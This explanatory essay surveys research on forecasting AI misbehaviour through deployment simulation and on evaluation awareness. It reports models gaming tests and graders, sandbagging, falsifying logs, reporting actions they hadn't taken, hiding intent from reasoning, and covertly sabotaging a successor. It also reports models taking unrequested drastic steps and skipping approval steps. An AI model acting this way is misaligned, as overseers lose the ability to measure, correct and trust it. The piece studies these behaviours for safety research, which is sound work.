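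Before releasing a new model, a developer could measure the environment's error by running the current model on its own conversations. Dividing the real rate by the simulated rate would give a scale factor, like those in particle physics. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 and a real rate of 56.0, which gives a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by this factor gives 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But across the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures, the same correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one unchanged. A scale factor is useful only if the simulation makes a similar error for both models, and it is also noisy for rare categories.

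The environment is hardest to copy when a model uses tools, because the results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Researchers had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this simulator had no extra help, a judge picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

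However, the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, partly to raise this number. A better check is to compare how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves in simulated and real sessions. OpenAI reports that the two rates were just about within the error bars.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons.

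In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were years older than the model. But errors for the six categories most related to agentic work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few involve anything like agentic work.

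Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four developers by how often a judge found any misalignment in their WildChat replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat.

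They offer two explanations. Everyday replies may reveal a general tendency that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, severe misbehaviour. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have scored other OpenAI models too favourably. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

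### Failures that the simulation would miss

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even if a million simulated replies contain no failures of a given kind, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion real replies. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That works only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that causes the failure, and a new ability may create situations that never arose before.

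The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. Everything before that reply came from the old model and a user responding to it. Suppose a failure takes five steps over a long conversation, and the new model has a 90% chance of taking each step once it has taken the previous ones. About 59% of such conversations would end in failure. If the old model never takes the first step, no recorded conversation contains the first four, and the simulation can never produce the fifth. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their graders labelled only the final reply, so they could still have missed a failure that builds up gradually.

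Finally, the same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. If it misses half of all cases in both, the two will agree, but both will be half the true rate. Human labels can correct for the grader's errors, as described earlier, but only for misbehaviour that people can recognise. Identifying some categories of misbehaviour depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and a model that hid its intent there would lower both the forecast and the measured rate.

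## When the trained model can recognise a synthetic environment

Physicists can misjudge the mass of a galaxy cluster, but observing the cluster doesn't change its mass. In alignment, the object under study is the model itself, which may act on a belief that it is being tested.

Part of this problem already appeared in the galaxy-cluster study, where the plain network relied on features peculiar to its simulation and a second simulator exposed this. But that network could not treat tests differently from real use. A language model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will also behave well in a held-out test if it recognises that one too.

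Small flaws can also matter more than they do in physics, where a slightly wrong simulation often makes an estimate only slightly wrong. One implausible email in an otherwise perfect scenario could convince a model that it is in a test, and its behaviour might then change completely.

The post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* calls a model's change in behaviour when it thinks it is being tested alignment's version of the observer effect. The comparison is loose, because in physics the effect comes from the instrument disturbing the object, while here it comes from the model's belief. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may change its behaviour just as much as one that is right.

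### How suspicion biases a measured rate

Take an invented model that misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It suspects a test in 90% of tests and in 20% of real use. Its rates of misbehaviour are then

$$r_{\text{test}}=0.9\times1\%+0.1\times10\%=1.9\%$$

$$r_{\text{real}}=0.2\times1\%+0.8\times10\%=8.2\%$$

The developer measures less than a quarter of the real rate, however many tests there are.

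More generally, let $s$ be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and $m_0$ the rate when it doesn't. Then

$$r_{\text{real}}-r_{\text{test}}=(s_{\text{test}}-s_{\text{real}})\,(m_0-m_1)$$

which here is $0.7\times9=6.3$ percentage points. The bias depends on how well the model tells tests from real use and on how much it changes its behaviour as a result. If either factor is zero, the test gives the right answer, so a model could recognise every test without making the results wrong. The formula assumes that $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the same in both settings, which requires the tests to resemble real use in every other way.

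The bias can also go the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. In that case $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and the test makes the model look worse than it is.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The yes-or-no belief in the invented example, with rates of 90% and 20%, has an AUC of 0.85, which is within this range, so those rates are plausible.

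However, these models were asked directly, and they probably notice less when nobody asks. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether they act on what they notice. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

The benchmark also showed that in deployment simulation, where a new model continues an old model's conversation, the conversation can still carry the old model's style. Models from all three companies rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. The difference in scores between writers remained when Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages with new ones from the model doing the judging.

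### Anti-scheming training

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an attempt to train it out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers taught the models to cite and apply a written specification that rules out deceptive and covert actions. The training environments covered one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules, while the 26 tests also covered others, such as sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

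| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Runs mentioning a test before | Runs mentioning a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

This is an impressive held-out result. But the 26 environments, however varied, are all tests, and a model could have learned to behave well in anything that looks like a test. Physicists had a similar problem with IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which seemed to share a feature nobody had identified.

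The researchers therefore checked whether awareness of being tested affected o3's behaviour by inserting remarks about being in a test into its reasoning, or removing them. Such remarks made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement could come from o3 recognising the tests more often.

Stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of o3's improvement, though. Its covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, but after training it mentioned a test in only 4.5% of runs, so at least 8 points of the fall must have come from runs in which it didn't. In those runs, the model had either really improved or recognised the test without writing that down, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

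Awareness can also rise without anti-scheming training. When OpenAI experimentally trained a model only for capabilities, with no safety training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

The researchers also deliberately gave o4-mini a fault by training it to sabotage its successor. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed this goal, but further probing still found cases in which the model pursued it. This is useful evidence about a known fault, although the researchers had not made the model resist the training. Apollo Research doesn't think these models were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming, partly because the models often misjudged the purpose of a test.

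### Reasoning about graders and monitors

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked more closely at that capabilities run, which was part of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as a hidden grader. This reasoning need not include the idea that the scenario is a test, and it may be wrong about what the grader rewards.

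Metagaming increased during training in both alignment tests and capability tests, even in an environment where the model's reasoning did not get longer. It also depended on incentives. Awareness of the test rose over training in an environment where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, but not in a variant where a low score would block it. The two versions have nearly the same text, so the scenario's artificial look can't be the only cause.

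In many environments, the model continued to misbehave as often as before, despite all this reasoning. Safety training then had very different effects in different environments:

| Environment | Metagaming late in the run | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour late in the run | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
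| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

Metagaming also suggests that a simple belief in "test" or "real use" doesn't explain how some models behave. Steering o3's activations along a direction between the two gave mixed results, and in some tests a push in either direction removed the misbehaviour. If a model instead responds to whether anyone is checking, then even in real use it might behave well in conversations that it thinks the developer monitors and worse in others. A misbehaviour rate measured on the first kind of conversation wouldn't apply to the second.

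Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure how far such beliefs change behaviour. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards coding style $A$ and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers style $B$. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

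$$\text{grader gap}=r_A(\text{grader wants }A)-r_A(\text{grader wants }B)$$

where $r_A$ is how often a copy uses style $A$. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers used documents because a model may distrust the same claims in a prompt.

The gap tended to grow over the o3 run. The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty, so that the grader rewarded either admitting failure or completing the task at any cost. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on which of these it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured the gap in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so their results don't describe the released model.

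### What models don't write down

Most developers measure awareness by having a judge model search the reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This method can make awareness appear to fall when it is rising. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell by about four-fifths, from 11.0% to 2.3%.

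A model can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of note in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. Even when the reasoning contained no detected mention of a test, one model used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another used them 65.3 points more often.

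Outside evaluators may have even less evidence, because some developers give them only summaries of the reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found more signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in summaries of it.

Because of these omissions, discarding the runs that mention a test may barely improve the estimate. Suppose the model in the invented example writes down its suspicion only a quarter of the time. In 1,000 tests, it suspects a test in 900 and mentions this in 225. The remaining 775 runs still include 675 in which it suspected a test, and about 17 of the 775 contain misbehaviour, or 2.2%. That is barely higher than the original 1.9% and far below the true rate of 10% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

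Reading a model's activations might reveal whether it recognises a test, but the available tools are not reliable enough. Donnelly and colleagues built a test model that adds a symbol to its answer when it recognises a test. They gave the detectors no information about what the symbol meant. They tried ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on words associated with the activations, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently predicted the symbol better than chance.

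A model's statements that it is being tested are still useful as a warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. But a low rate of such statements is weak reassurance, and it may become weaker, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

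### More realistic audits

If models recognise tests by their flaws, developers can try to remove those flaws. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this with Petri, the automated auditor.

In critique refinement, a copy of the target model helps to improve each of the auditor's actions:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
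2. The copy explains what makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice.
3. The copy compares the versions in pairs and picks the one most like real use.
4. The audit continues with that version.

The other method, DISH, is for coding audits. It runs the target inside the software that real users run, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are real. The table shows the realism win rate, where 50% would mean that the judge can't tell audits from real transcripts.

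| Target model | All audits, standard | All audits, critique refinement | Coding audits, standard | Coding audits, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding audits, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, for example 9% for GPT-5.5. Critique refinement also reduced stated awareness, while DISH alone hardly affected it. Only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant.

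As with the networks trained to agree on Pythia and Herwig, the gains from critique refinement may be somewhat inflated, because one copy of the target chooses the auditor's actions and another judges the finished audit. A judge from another model family, or human readers, would give a more independent check.

Even so, most audits remain easy to recognise, and high-stakes plots are only part of the reason. The researchers also gave the auditor the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. With the task fixed in this way, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in its scenarios, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was, so better files and tools would not help much there.

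### What realism changed besides recognition

Critique refinement also changed which misbehaviour appeared. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The more realistic audits usually gave it someone to talk to inside the company, and it raised the matter there instead.

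Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in the standard audits. In the realistic audits, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken, and skipped approval steps that the realistic system prompts introduced.

So a change in the score doesn't show how much of the model's good behaviour came from recognising the test. The realistic audits were also longer, subtler and more gradual, and a model that never thought about tests might have shown the same change. In the formula, the method changes $m_0$ and $m_1$ as well as $s_{\text{test}}$.

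Making audits more realistic also made them stray from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cause was the advice GPT-5.5 gave as critic. Only 9% of its critiques mentioned the audit's goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Without attention to the goal, a blackmail test, for example, can easily be made more realistic by removing the blackmail. The gains in realism remained among the audits that stayed on topic.

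The computing could also be used for longer audits. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the standard auditor about 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several attempts, the worst attempt revealed more misbehaviour than critique refinement did but was much less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations". If gaming is the main concern, they recommend critique refinement.

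### Do models act on what they recognise?

Several results support the view that current models seldom change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than 1% between conditions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage by Gemini agents to nearly zero. If those agents had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests, greater realism should have increased the sabotage.

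Other results, including the experiments on o3's reasoning, suggest the opposite. In *Value Leakage*, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model say less often that it was being tested and misbehave more.

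The disagreement is partly about what the experiments change. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed written remarks, but as with the type-hint models, behaviour can stay the same when the remarks disappear. A small effect could therefore mean either that the belief doesn't matter or that the model still held it after the edit. Suppressing features may change the belief itself, but it may also disturb other things. The safest conclusion is that the effect varies a lot between models and tests, so a developer has to measure it for each new model.

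A test can still be accurate if the model suspects real conversations of being tests as often as it suspects the tests themselves. If the invented model suspected a test in 90% of real conversations too, it would misbehave in 1.9% of them, the same rate as in the test. But the AUCs in *EvalDetectBench* show that models can tell tests from real conversations fairly well, at least when asked. Models also very rarely state suspicion in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Even a test that was accurate for this reason could stop being so. If the model later learned to recognise real users, its misbehaviour with them could rise towards 10% while its test score stayed the same.

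Realism may also improve more slowly than detection. An earlier version of critique refinement raised the win rate from 66% to 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3% to 11% for the more capable Opus 4.7. So the improved audits were slightly less convincing to Opus 4.7 than the standard ones were to Sonnet 4.6. The critic improves along with the target, which may help, but it has to find every flaw because the target needs only one to recognise the audit.

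Replaying real conversations avoids much of this, and Ahlqvist and colleagues note that it gives awareness rates close to those in real traffic. For situations that real conversations don't contain, it also makes sense to work on the other factor in the formula. Measurements like the grader gap can show whether a model's behaviour depends on who is checking, and an unrealistic test is much less misleading if it doesn't.

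### Synthetic documents that a model can recognise

Training data can also be recognisable as synthetic. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AIs raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents, and documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it. The method resembles the use of constitutional documents and stories in *Teaching Claude Why*.

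*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the concern that this will stop working once models understand their own situation. Language models are good at guessing where a text came from, and nothing else in the training data refers to these documents. A capable model might work out that its developers had invented evidence about the world because they didn't trust it. It might then identify with the familiar fictional rebel who discovers that his world is an illusion. The post calls this speculative.

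One commenter replies that there is no evidence for such resentment, and that ordinary safety training seems at least as likely to cause it. The commenter adds that developers could tell the model the documents are synthetic, citing Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the stated reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. The author supports telling the model, but notes that Slocum and colleagues used far less synthetic text, and that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were brittle in their study.

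Another commenter doubts that a model would recognise the documents as synthetic early enough to matter. The commenter argues that a model has little awareness of its situation while it learns from them, and that once it has more, it would have to remember them in detail and pick them out from all the other synthetic text in its training. By then, the documents will have served their purpose if they have given later training a good starting point. The author replies that documents about the world differ from synthetic coding or reasoning exercises because a model may care about what is true.

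That distinction seems the most useful part of the dispute. A document explaining what Anthropic wants from Claude is still accurate after Claude learns that a language model wrote it, and a story presented as fiction makes no claim to be true. A fabricated news report about an AI that never existed is much more likely to lose its influence if Claude recognises it as synthetic. The author also prefers the first approach and gives Claude's constitution as an example.

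An ordinary audit could not settle the question, because a model that mistrusted its developers might be especially careful in tests it recognised. A more direct experiment would be to train copies of a model on the same documents, with and without a label saying they are synthetic, and repeat this with larger models. If the label made no difference at any size, developers could include it without making training less effective. If unlabelled documents worked worse as models grew, that would be the first real evidence for the worry.
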